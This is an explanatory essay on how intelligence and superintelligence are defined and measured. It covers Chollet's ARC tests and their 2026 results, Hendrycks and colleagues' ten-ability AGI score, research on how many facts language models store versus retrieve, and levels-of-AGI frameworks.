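Suppose two systems learn a new card game. Both reach a skill of 0.8, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.5, so the numerator is 0.4 for each. The first system started with priors of 0.1 and needed experience of 0.1, so it scores 2. The second started with the same priors but needed experience of 0.7, so it scores 0.5. Built-in knowledge and practice lower the score equally, so the second system would also have scored 0.5 if its programmers had given it priors of 0.7 and it had needed experience of only 0.1.

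Chollet argues that learners need knowledge, and that people learn quickly because they are born with useful assumptions about the world. In his account, though, having a lot of knowledge doesn't by itself make a learner efficient.

A large memory can produce a high score on a familiar task. A program could store a million screens from a video game, each with the right button to press. When shown a new screen, it would find the most similar stored one and press the same button. With enough screens, it would play superbly. If the designers then changed one rule, so that gold coins hurt the player, a child would stop collecting coins after a mishap or two. The program would go on collecting them, and another million screens from the old game would not help. Chollet argues that a table of this kind could "solve" any task that supplies unlimited training data.

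He thought the neural networks of 2019 were not very different. OpenAI Five learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

Legg and Hutter would call a gigantic lookup table intelligent if it succeeded in enough environments. Ng also counts systems that rely on memorisation as intelligent if their results are good enough, and treats efficient learning as a separate dimension of intelligence. Chollet says a finished program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a mathematical proof, so he would attribute the intelligence to whoever filled in the table.

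This fits the video game well but some people badly. A doctor who can learn nothing new after a brain injury might still make excellent diagnoses from what she knew before. By Chollet's definition, she would have almost no intelligence, which few of her patients would accept. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, reasonably doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it.

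### How the ARC tests hold knowledge constant

Chollet also designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each task has about three worked examples. Each example is a pair of grids of coloured squares, and the same rule turns the first grid into the second every time. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one task, a diagonal line grows until it hits a red obstacle and then rebounds.

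The tasks contain no words and no pictures of real things. They assume only what some developmental psychologists think people are born with: a sense that objects hold together and persist, that some things pursue goals, that small quantities can be counted and compared, and that shapes have positions and symmetries. So everyone should start with roughly the same relevant knowledge. Chollet kept 200 of the original 1,000 tasks private so that developers could not solve them in advance and write the answers into a program.

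In 2019 he knew of no machine-learning method that seemed able to approach the test. Later systems did well on it, partly by using much more computation, and its organisers responded with ARC-AGI-2. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 per cent of the private tasks.

ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026. It consists of small games without instructions. Players have to explore, work out what counts as winning and then plan how to win. The score also depends on how many actions a player uses compared with a human baseline. To set that baseline, the organisers tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

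ARC Prize, which runs the tests, lists results up to 20 November 2026. The table gives the percentage scores of three leading models and one smaller one.

| Model and developer | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2, OpenAI | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.00 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, Google | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.09 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.72 |
| Inkling 2 Small, Thinking Machines | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.55 |

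The leading models score close to the maximum on all three tests. The last row shows that a model can do very well on the grids and fail almost completely at the games, so the tests are not interchangeable.

Scores on the games rose fast. The blogger ddxgz reports 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. In July GPT-5.6 reached 7.78 per cent and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent, and in September GPT-6 reached 99.95 per cent.

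Part of the rise came from changes in how models kept track of a game. The Decoder, a news site, reported that the official set-up discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action, and that OpenAI objected. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 per cent when the model could carry forward only the notes it had written, and 99.9 per cent when it could also keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. So scores on a test that gives no advantage to stored facts can still depend heavily on whether the player remembers what it has just worked out.

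In the set-up that preserved its reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. This is strong evidence of efficient learning within a game, but counting actions leaves out everything the model learned before the game began. A language model is trained on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. Chollet's formula would count whatever part of that text helps with the games, though it is hard to say how large that part is.

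*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, also found that systems with similar accuracy differed in cost-efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. ARC Prize itself does not call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most real-world situations.

### A share for general knowledge

Hendrycks, Song and many co-authors, including Omohundro and Yoshua Bengio, count knowledge directly as part of intelligence in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the range and level of ability of a well-educated adult. They base their list of ten abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. The list leaves out physical abilities such as touch and movement. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count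 as an AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Recalling what is in long-term memory | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

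The points for general knowledge are divided equally among common sense, science, social science, history and culture. One question is what happens if someone drops a glass bottle on concrete, and another is about the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Recall is a separate ability because a system can store a fact and still fail to produce it, or produce something false instead. An examiner might test for false answers by asking which strategy won Napoleon his South African campaign. A good answer points out that Napoleon never fought there.

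GPT-5 did best on the abilities that training on a lot of text helps most, and it scored zero on storing new memories. If a user told it about her novel on Monday, it could not reliably summarise the ending on Tuesday. These scores are from 2025, and newer models would presumably do better, at least at reasoning, but a full set of newer scores is hard to find. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses the 2025 scores.

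Hendrycks and colleagues argue that searching outside sources can hide that a model cannot reliably recall what its parameters store, or that it has no lasting memory of its own experiences. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say they create a brittle illusion of general ability. Another workaround is to use a very long context in place of long-term memory, which they think becomes too expensive and unreliable when a task requires weeks of accumulated detail.

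The argument is stronger for experiences than for public facts. An engineer who checks the melting point of gallium in a handbook is not hiding much, and many employers would prefer her to check. But no handbook records what a particular client disliked about last week's design. She could keep notes and search them, as an AI system can. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that fetching notes doesn't replace a memory that changes how a system works. Astra's lower score with notes alone gives them some support, but Astra scored 99.9 per cent without any change to its parameters, so a well-managed context can be enough for a task as long as one of these games.

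Critics have mostly objected to how the scores are combined. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system could earn 9 points for speed while being unable to retain anything new, and doubts that such a system would be generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to taking a simple average and proposes a score that depends on how coherent the abilities are. A system with full marks for nine abilities and none for the tenth has an ordinary average of 90 per cent, but its geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is zero.

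Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated this. They warn that a system that scored 90 per cent overall but zero for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores.

### One system under both accounts

Suppose the imaginary system reasons perfectly, stores few facts and can search anything. Suppose it also gets full marks for the seven abilities other than knowledge, storing memories and recall. This assumption is generous, because perfect reasoning doesn't guarantee good hearing or knowledge of English spelling. Suppose, finally, that the system has common sense and admits ignorance when it can't recall something.

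| Ability | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 2 | 10 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Recall | 4 | 10 |
| The other seven | 70 | 70 |
| Total | 76 | 90 |

With search, it is the system with amnesia that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, and without search it loses another 14 points. It is not an AGI by their definition in either case, even if its bridge designs are brilliant. Adding an encyclopedia to its parameters would not change this, because it still could not form lasting memories.

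Chollet's account gives nearly the opposite result. Having few stored facts does not count against the system, and the ARC tasks do not require it to look anything up. If it also learns new skills from little practice, it could count as far more intelligent than any person. But perfect reasoning from known premises does not guarantee that kind of learning. A system could draw every valid conclusion from what it is told and still be poor at guessing the rule behind three coloured grids. Newell measured intelligence by how fully a system uses its knowledge, so he would have rated it highly whether or not it learned quickly.

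### What each account is for

A hospital that needs a doctor for tonight's shift should choose the one who already knows the most medicine, while a medical school choosing students should care more about how well they learn. The hospital and the school could rank the same applicants differently even if they agreed on how much each one knows and how well each one learns.

Chollet's purpose resembles the medical school's. He wanted to stop researchers from mistaking trained skill for progress towards general AI, and he says his is not the "one true" definition. He hoped that builders would use an approximation of his formula as a target. That would make intelligence the builders' aim, but he doesn't explain why the machine itself would pursue learning.

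Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to show how far current systems are from a capable adult and which abilities they lack. Adults know things, so a comparison that left out knowledge would be incomplete. They don't intend the score to measure economic value, and they admit that other weights could be reasonable.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that definitions based on performance can be loose enough for existing systems to pass easily, and that Chollet's can be so narrow that it measures only aptitude for one kind of puzzle. It adds that neither Chollet's definition nor the one based on human tests makes clear whether performing tasks on request is enough. A system that never chose a goal of its own might therefore satisfy either.

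The difference in purpose explains much of the disagreement, but it doesn't settle how few facts a system can store and still reason well. Nguyen lists knowledge and efficiency as separate facets of intelligence, but they could still depend on each other. If good reasoning turned out to require a large store of facts, nobody could build the imaginary system, and the two accounts would disagree less often about systems people can build.

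## From 2020 to 2026: whether facts must be stored or can be looked up

When a language model answers that the capital of Mongolia is Ulaanbaatar, the answer has to come from its parameters, because the model has no list of capitals to consult. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys what researchers have learned about how this happens in transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models.

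A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward step then processes each token's list separately. One leading hypothesis is that the feed-forward steps hold most of the facts and work like a memory:

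output = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is the list of numbers for one token, K is a table of keys and V is a table of values. The model compares x with every key, f turns the weak matches into roughly zero, and the model adds up the values for the strong matches. Suppose the first number in x is 1 when the text mentions Mongolia, and the second is 1 when the next word should be a capital city. The key (1, 1) then scores 2 if both are true and 1 if only one is. If f turns scores of 1 or less into roughly zero, the model adds this key's value only when the next word should be the capital of Mongolia, and the value makes "Ulaanbaatar" more likely. Real lists have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and one key may respond to several unrelated things.

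Other researchers think attention matters more. Jia and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers blocked parts of a model while it recalled facts. Early feed-forward steps mainly added information about the subject, and later attention steps mainly picked out the requested attribute. A fact therefore seems to depend on several parts of the network working together, which suggests that it will be hard to remove facts without damaging anything else.

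Retrieval avoids this by putting text in the context. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces the current approach to two systems from 2020, REALM and RAG. Typically, software splits documents into passages, and a separate neural network gives each passage a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The network does the same for the question. The software then finds the passages whose lists are most similar to the question's and places their text before the question, so the language model only has to read the answer.

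Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and early member of OpenAI, calls what a model has in its parameters a "hazy recollection" of its training text and compares the context to working memory. In the same interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared the two by size. Llama 3, a model with 70 billion parameters, learned from 15 trillion tokens, so its parameters have room for about 0.07 bits per token. It uses about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, some 35 million times as much. This ratio exaggerates the difference, because most of the 320 kilobytes is working space and the token itself carries at most about 17 bits. But even 17 bits is more than 200 times 0.07, which helps explain why models quote text in their context better than text from their training.

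### How many facts fit

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used biographies of invented people to measure how much a model's parameters can store. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, which the short biographies stated in varied wording. Because the facts were random, a model could not infer them from anything else it had learned. They trained models of many sizes on up to 20 million biographies and calculated how many bits each model must have stored to recall the facts as accurately as it did. The result was consistently about 2 bits per parameter.

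One of these people takes about 48 bits to describe, not counting the name. The birth date takes 16 bits, since there are 67,200 possible dates, and the other facts together take 32. The place of work takes none, since it follows from the employer. A model with a billion parameters could therefore hold about 42 million such people.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random strings of tokens and measured how much further the strings could be compressed with the model than without it. Doubling the number of bits used to represent each parameter raised the figure only from 3.51 to 3.83.

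The two results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. In the test with random strings, anything that made the next token easier to predict counted as memory, and the model saw each string in a fixed form. The models that learned the biographies had to connect each name to its facts across many different sentences, and further training could teach them to answer questions about those facts. Some capacity presumably goes into making facts usable, although neither experiment measures how much separately. The number of bits stored per parameter also depends on the details of training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues with random labels and a different family of small models, and measured only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

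In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier experiments underestimated capacity because the models were trained too briefly and with too little tuning. They looked for the narrowest one-layer model that could perfectly memorise a given number of random facts, from 45 to 49,920. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so each small increase in width multiplied the number of facts the model could memorise.

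Their parameter count leaves out the table that gives every entity its own list of numbers, which they report separately. A model of width 16 has 3,312 parameters outside this table. For 10,000 entities, the table adds another 160,000, and it grows with every new entity. The experiment is good evidence that the rest of the network can be very small, but it doesn't show that a whole model can store exponentially more facts than its size suggests.

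With 2 bits per parameter as the cautious figure and 3.6 as the generous one, the capacities are as follows.

| Parameters | At 2 bits each | At 3.6 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 250 megabytes | 450 megabytes |
| 7 billion | 1.75 gigabytes | 3.15 gigabytes |
| 1 trillion | 250 gigabytes | 450 gigabytes |

Allen-Zhu and Li put the English Wikipedia at 4.5 billion words in early 2024. At six characters a word, including the space, and compressed to about one bit per character, its text would take up about 3.4 gigabytes. A billion-parameter model could store at most an eighth of that. But the facts in an article take up much less room than its sentences, and they believe that all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks comes to less than 14 billion bits. If so, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold it all.

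A model with room for a fact won't necessarily learn it. The figure of 2 bits required each fact to appear about 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, it fell to 1 bit. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, the capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special token, much as a web address marks where a page came from, reduced the loss to a factor of two. Ordinary web text is full of junk and mentions most facts rarely. This helps explain another estimate, which Basareh and colleagues cite, that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise Wikidata, a large public database of facts.

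### Recall and model size

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested whether newer models store more in the same space. The test has 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity, and the hardest are about things like the founding years of little-known institutions or the work of rarely cited researchers. Reasoning doesn't help much with these, because even someone who knows a great deal about universities can't work out what year a particular one opened.

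Across 93 models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, scores rose by a roughly constant amount each time model size grew by a given factor. Among 100 models with known release dates, scores for models of the same size improved by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the number of parameters needed for recall had fallen as quickly as the number needed for general ability, the improvement would have been about 1.3 points a month. According to Li, a model with 7 billion parameters in 2026 could match one with 70 billion from 2023 on reasoning tests.

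Size and score fit closely partly because of how Li chose the questions. Li dropped any question that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which removed some of the cases that would have weakened the fit. This affects the result about release dates less, because that result compares models of similar size.

Li also tracked models' answers about an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024 GPT-4o had learned that the contest existed but made up the names of its challenges. Nine months later Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave nineteen correct names from one year's contest, and by April 2026 several leading models could name challenges from more than one year. Leading models are evidently still acquiring obscure facts, probably in part because they are larger. But no existing model comes close to storing everything a user might ask about. Even one with 1.6 trillion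 parameters could not reliably name both the field and one real work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

### The cognitive core

If reasoning ability fits into smaller models every year and factual recall doesn't, one response is to stop storing most facts in the model. Karpathy calls such a model a cognitive core. It would keep what he describes as the algorithms of thought, such as strategies for solving problems and the idea of an experiment, and would look up nearly everything else.

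A model trained to predict internet text picks up knowledge and also develops general methods, such as continuing a pattern it has just encountered. Karpathy regards these as two unrelated results of the same training. He thinks the knowledge is probably a hindrance, because models rely on memory when they should be reasoning. When he wrote a small language-model program in an unusual style, AI coding assistants kept trying to replace his own routine for coordinating several processors with the standard one. The standard routine was so common in their training data that they treated its deliberate omission as a mistake.

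He also points out that people are bad at memorising, which forces them to look for patterns, while a language model can recite a random string after seeing it once or twice. Experiments by Morris and colleagues give this idea some support, because their models memorised individual texts until they ran out of capacity and only then began to rely more on general patterns. But the models people use are already far past that point. A model with 8 billion parameters can memorise around 3.6 gigabytes, and Morris and colleagues mention one of that size that was trained on about 7,000 gigabytes of text. If Karpathy is right that such models still remember too much, training them on more text will not necessarily solve that problem.

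Karpathy guessed that a very good core might need only a billion parameters. He said that in twenty years people could have a productive conversation with such a model, and that it would detect when it had to look something up. Patel thought even a billion might be too many, given how fast small models had improved. Karpathy gave no calculation in reply, only his feeling that anything interesting should need "at least a billion knobs".

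Karpathy says current models are so much larger because of their training data. Most internet text is poor, including long runs of stock-market symbols, and models use most of their capacity to compress it. In a 2024 comment quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, he wrote that examples of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data. He concluded that models would have to get larger before they could get smaller, because it would take large models to rewrite the data into a form from which small ones could learn to think. The core would therefore depend heavily on earlier models that did store the facts.

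Sam Altman described a similar ideal in mid-2025, "a very tiny model that has superhuman reasoning capabilities", with a trillion tokens of context and access to every tool imaginable (BigDATAwire, 2025). He added that OpenAI was not about to release one. Constellation Research's *OpenAI's enterprise business surging, says Altman* reports that he also said it wouldn't matter whether the model itself had the knowledge. Altman's version resembles the imaginary system that designs bridges with a search engine, except that its context could hold a whole library. At three quarters of a word per token, a trillion tokens would hold the English Wikipedia more than 160 times over.

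### Reasons to keep facts inside

Sean Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, would like small models to succeed because they could run on a phone and would leave a few large laboratories with less power, but he doubts that they will. He mainly worries that reasoning may depend on the facts that a designer would remove. People learn a technique from particular examples and can apply it generally only after a lot of practice. A law student learns what negligence is from actual cases, and if every case were erased from her memory, it is far from obvious that she would still have the concept.

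Goedecke also suspects that a model needs many parameters to reason well, even if it doesn't store facts. He cites research by Anthropic in which a question about dogs activated only a "dog" pattern in a small model, while a larger one also had recognisable patterns for broader ideas such as "animal" and "pet". If broad concepts like these don't fit in a small model, searching the web won't supply them. Few people might use even a good core while much larger models remained better at everything. He notes that small models overtook GPT-3.5 long ago, but people mostly still preferred the large ones.

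A searcher also has to know what to ask, as Lenat and Feigenbaum pointed out, though quite general knowledge may be enough. Suppose a gardener's tomatoes wilt because the roots of a nearby black walnut tree release a substance that harms them. If she knows that some plants poison their neighbours, she will probably look up the walnut and find the answer in a minute. She doesn't need to know anything about walnuts, but without the general idea she would have no reason to suspect the tree.

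Karpathy accepts a version of this. He says a model that had to look up everything couldn't think in its head, so it should keep a basic curriculum and leave out only the esoteric knowledge. This brings him fairly close to his critics, and the remaining dispute is over how large the curriculum has to be.

Even when a system knows what to look up, a long chain of lookups can easily fail. Suppose each lookup succeeds 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Four lookups will all succeed 81 per cent of the time, and twenty only 36 per cent. The system does better if it can recognise a bad result and try once more.

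| Failures the system notices | Four lookups all succeed | Twenty lookups all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 36% |
| Half | 90% | 59% |
| All | 99% | 95% |

Noticing a failure often takes stored knowledge. An engineer who reads that a certain steel melts at 150 °C will suspect a misprint if she knows roughly what the melting point of steel is, even if she doesn't know the exact figure. Knowing some of the facts outright also helps, because if she already knows sixteen of the twenty, she is back to four lookups.

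Real failures are rarely independent. If a database has no good entries on salt corrosion, every question about it will fail, and asking again won't help. On other subjects, the same system might complete long chains of lookups without trouble. Assuming independence gives only a rough guide to how quickly small errors accumulate, but it explains why a lookup that works nineteen times out of twenty might be good enough for a trivia question and far too unreliable for designing a bridge, which depends on many lookups.

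### Training on text or searching it

Singh and colleagues made the most direct comparison of storage and lookup. They trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text, then let them search a separate store of up to 20 billion tokens. They used nine tests covering science, common sense and general knowledge, and gave the model the five best-matching passages for each question.

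With a store of only one token per model parameter, the models typically got 91 per cent of the largest improvement that any store gave them. Models with 728 million parameters or more got 72 to 92 per cent as much benefit from a store of text they had already trained on as from one of unfamiliar text. So most of the benefit came from access to text that the model had trained on but could not reliably recall. This fits the finding that a fact must come up hundreds of times in training before a model stores it well.

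Whether smaller or larger models benefited more depended on the measure. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a piece of text, so lower is better. For a one-word answer, it is 1 divided by the probability the model gives that answer. Smaller models improved more in perplexity, but larger models improved more in accuracy on most of the multiple-choice tests. An invented example shows how both can be true.

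| | Probability of right answer | Probability of best wrong answer | Perplexity of right answer | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 10% | 30% | 10 | Wrong |
| Small model with a passage | 20% | 40% | 5 | Wrong |
| Large model alone | 40% | 45% | 2.5 | Wrong |
| Large model with a passage | 50% | 35% | 2 | Right |

The passage halves the small model's perplexity but also makes a tempting wrong answer more likely. It lowers the large model's perplexity less, but it changes which answer the model picks. Accuracy matters more than perplexity for getting correct answers, and by that measure retrieval helped the models that already had more stored knowledge. This is some evidence against the hope that search can make up for a small model's lack of knowledge.

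Singh and colleagues also calculated how much training each token in a searchable store can replace. Retrieval was a poor substitute for training in models with fewer than about five training tokens per parameter. Above that ratio, each stored token replaced several training tokens. The models apparently had to learn a certain amount before they could make good use of what they retrieved.

However, their lookup system matched questions to passages with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a network with about 8 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the largest model in the experiment. The search engine therefore stored a good deal of knowledge about which passages are relevant to which questions. Counting only the small model's parameters would underestimate how much knowledge the whole system needed.

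### A small model that reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HRM-Text*, built a model with a billion parameters, about the size of Karpathy's imagined core. It runs the text through the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters. Training cost about $1,500 and used 40 billion different tokens, a tiny amount by current standards. Each training example was an instruction with a response. The table compares the model with larger open models on competition mathematics (MATH), school word problems (GSM8K) and the broad multiple-choice test MMLU.

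| Model | Parameters | MATH | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM-Text | 1 billion | 56.2 | 84.5 | 60.7 |
| Ouro | 1.4 billion | 22.4 | 78.9 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | 2 billion | 34.2 | 53.0 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 48.0 | 77.7 | 58.0 |
| Olmo 3 | 7 billion | 40.0 | 75.5 | 65.8 |

HRM-Text scores highest on both mathematics tests but comes fourth of the five on MMLU, which depends more on knowledge. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that designers can at least partly separate reasoning from factual coverage. They suggest pairing a compact reasoning model with an outside store of facts, although HRM-Text itself cannot look anything up.

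A closer comparison makes the separation between reasoning and knowledge look less clear. Wang and colleagues also trained an ordinary transformer of the same size, with the same method and amount of computation. The new design scored 7.8 points higher on MATH and 7.6 points higher on MMLU. If it improved only reasoning, one would expect a smaller gain on MMLU, unless MMLU depends on reasoning more than people assume. The model's strength in mathematics may come as much from its training data, which included several large sets of mathematics problems with synthetic answers. Larger models presumably generated many of those answers, which is roughly the route Karpathy expected.

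The data also contained facts. The training examples came from a pool that included 21.7 billion tokens of rewritten Wikipedia. HRM-Text is good evidence that a model can reason respectably about mathematics without training on trillions of tokens. But nobody deliberately kept facts out of the data, so it can't show how well a model would reason if it had learned almost no facts.

### Looking up methods

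Models may be able to look up methods as well as facts. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (Wu, Sachan and colleagues, 2026) split a large public collection of worked solutions into 32 million short entries, each pairing a small question with a procedure for answering it. At the start of a problem, a model described its immediate difficulty and received procedures for similar difficulties. It then made several attempts, and the system favoured the shorter ones because long attempts often involve a lot of backtracking.

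The researchers tested three models on mathematics, science and programming. The table shows the percentage scores of the largest, Qwen3-32B, on four of the six tests. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition, GPQA-Diamond is a set of very difficult science questions, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| Test | No search | Google search | Retrieved methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 58.6 | 76.7 | 76.7 |
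| GPQA-Diamond | 66.9 | 67.8 | 67.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, older problems | 38.7 | 38.2 | 46.2 |
| LiveCodeBench, newer problems | 46.5 | 42.6 | 50.3 |

Web search helped a great deal in the mathematics competition, although that test has only 30 problems. The model could search only pages from before 2024, so it couldn't look up the competition's answers. Search made almost no difference on the science questions and lowered both programming scores. For programming, knowing how to proceed seems to have been more useful than background reading.

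Across all three models and six tests, retrieved methods raised the average score from 50 to 58 per cent. Favouring shorter attempts, without any retrieval, raised it to about 53 per cent, which leaves a gain of about five points from retrieval. That gain counts against the view that facts can be looked up but skills can't. However, all three models had at least 7 billion parameters and extensive training in reasoning. Written methods may help only a model that already has some skill, just as a recipe that calls for folding in egg whites helps only a cook who knows what folding is. Wu and colleagues did not test smaller models, so it remains unclear how much skill a model needs.

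### Memory inside the network

The AI company DeepSeek has tried a design between storage and retrieval. Its Engram memory, from 2026, is a large table inside the model. The model uses the last few tokens of the text, such as "Great Barrier Reef", to look up an entry, which it adds to its internal numbers. An ordinary transformer has to use computation to recognise that these three words name a single thing. A model with the table can look that up and use the computation for something else. Training sets the entries, so the knowledge is still stored in the model, but in a separate table that takes little computation to read.

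Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Is Not Always Needed*, added this kind of memory to two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on biology and chemistry. The effect varied a lot. With the memory, the larger model put the steps of a laboratory procedure in exactly the right order 43 per cent of the time, up from 39, but its accuracy on questions about such procedures stayed at 60 per cent. Extra training on the task, without the memory, also left that accuracy at 60 per cent, but the training and the memory together lowered it to 39 per cent.

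A retrieved association can evidently distract a model from reasoning it would otherwise have got right. Bi and colleagues therefore added a component that decides, before the model starts to answer, whether to use the memory and how strongly. Accuracy on the procedure questions then rose to 61 per cent. Most of the other gains were small, and some of those in chemistry were well within the variation between runs. The large fall in accuracy is more informative, because it shows that a system with access to everything also needs to judge when to ignore what it finds, since even a relevant entry can do harm at the wrong moment.

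A model may also fail to combine facts it has stored. It may know that a certain composer was born in Bergen and that Bergen is in Norway, but still fail to say in which country the composer was born. Basareh and colleagues found that their tiny models could store more facts when some followed from pairs of others in this way, so the models must have exploited the connection. But the models also saw the combined facts during training, so the experiment tested how efficiently they stored facts, not whether they could join two facts for the first time. Basareh and colleagues also cite a study in which one attention layer was enough for memorising, while reasoning and generalising took two or three.

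Allen-Zhu and Li likewise distinguish recalling a birthday from comparing two birthdays, and say that models can learn the comparison with further training. The task is easier when both facts are in the context, or when the model writes down the first before it looks for the second, because it can then read the intermediate result. In this respect, a fact that a model has just looked up may be more useful than one it has stored.

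### Which knowledge can stay outside

Rare facts, such as the founding year of a small museum, are the best candidates to keep in a database outside the model and look up when needed. They take up space in the model that no improvement in training has yet reduced, models recall them badly, and hardly any task needs more than a few of them.

The same goes for facts that change. *Mixture-of-Memories* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a store in which an operator can write new facts without retraining. A gate estimates whether a stored answer fits the question, and if the gate rejects it, the model answers unaided. This makes it convenient to record that a bridge closed yesterday. However, when the gate accepts an entry, the system only copies out the stored answer. To work out how the closure affects tomorrow's deliveries, the model also needs its own knowledge of what bridges are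 for.

Concepts like that one are much harder to store outside the model. A model can look up a definition of corrosion, but it needs other concepts to understand the definition. It also needs a rough idea of what exists, for example that building codes vary between countries or that somebody probably keeps records of salt in the air. This knowledge is broad but not detailed. A librarian who has read few of the books in her library can still find nearly anything in it, because she knows what sorts of books there are.

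Methods are an intermediate case. Wu and colleagues' work suggests that a capable model can get many of them from outside, but it must still recognise which method suits the problem and carry it out correctly. No experiment described here removed facts from a model while leaving its concepts and methods intact. Singh and colleagues came closest by varying the amount of training text, but a model trained on less text also has a poorer grasp of language and of everything else. The size of Karpathy's basic curriculum is therefore still a guess.

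Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones of late 2026. The storage results probably carry over best, because Li found the same relationship between size and recall up to 1.6 trillion parameters. The retrieval results are harder to extend. Between 30 million and 3 billion parameters, the benefit of retrieval shrank with size on one measure and grew on another, and the experiment doesn't show which trend would continue in a model several hundred times as large. A larger model needs fewer lookups because it stores more facts, but it is also better at searching for the right page and recognizing when the page is wrong.

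## From 2023 to 2026: how to tell whether a system is superintelligent

Anyone who wants to call a system superintelligent has to decide how well it must perform, at how many things, and compared with whom. The answers researchers, legislators and companies have given since 2023 differ so much that the same system can pass one test and fail another badly.

### Levels of performance and generality

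In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind grade performance and generality separately. They call a system general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would compare a translation program with people who know both languages.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
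|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early language program | ChatGPT |
| Competent | Better than half of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | Better than 90 per cent | Grammarly | None |
| Virtuoso | Better than 99 per cent | Deep Blue | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

"Levels of AGI" reserves the term ASI for general systems at its top level of performance, so AlphaFold is superhuman but too narrow to be a superintelligence. The paper grades autonomy separately, from tools to independent agents. A system could therefore reach the top performance level and still do nothing until someone gave it a task.

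A machine that was the second-best lawyer in the world, the second-best chemist, and so on through every profession would not reach the top level. It would be only a virtuoso, because someone could beat it at each task, yet no human being would come close to its overall ability. Genewein and colleagues allow for such a case, saying that a system at the level of human experts across a broad range of tasks, but not above it, would arguably be a form of superintelligence too.

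### Tens of thousands of experts

Their own definition is much stricter. For nearly all human tasks, an ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. A group of 20,000 experts could put 200,000 person-years into the problem, and the ASI would have to do better within a year.

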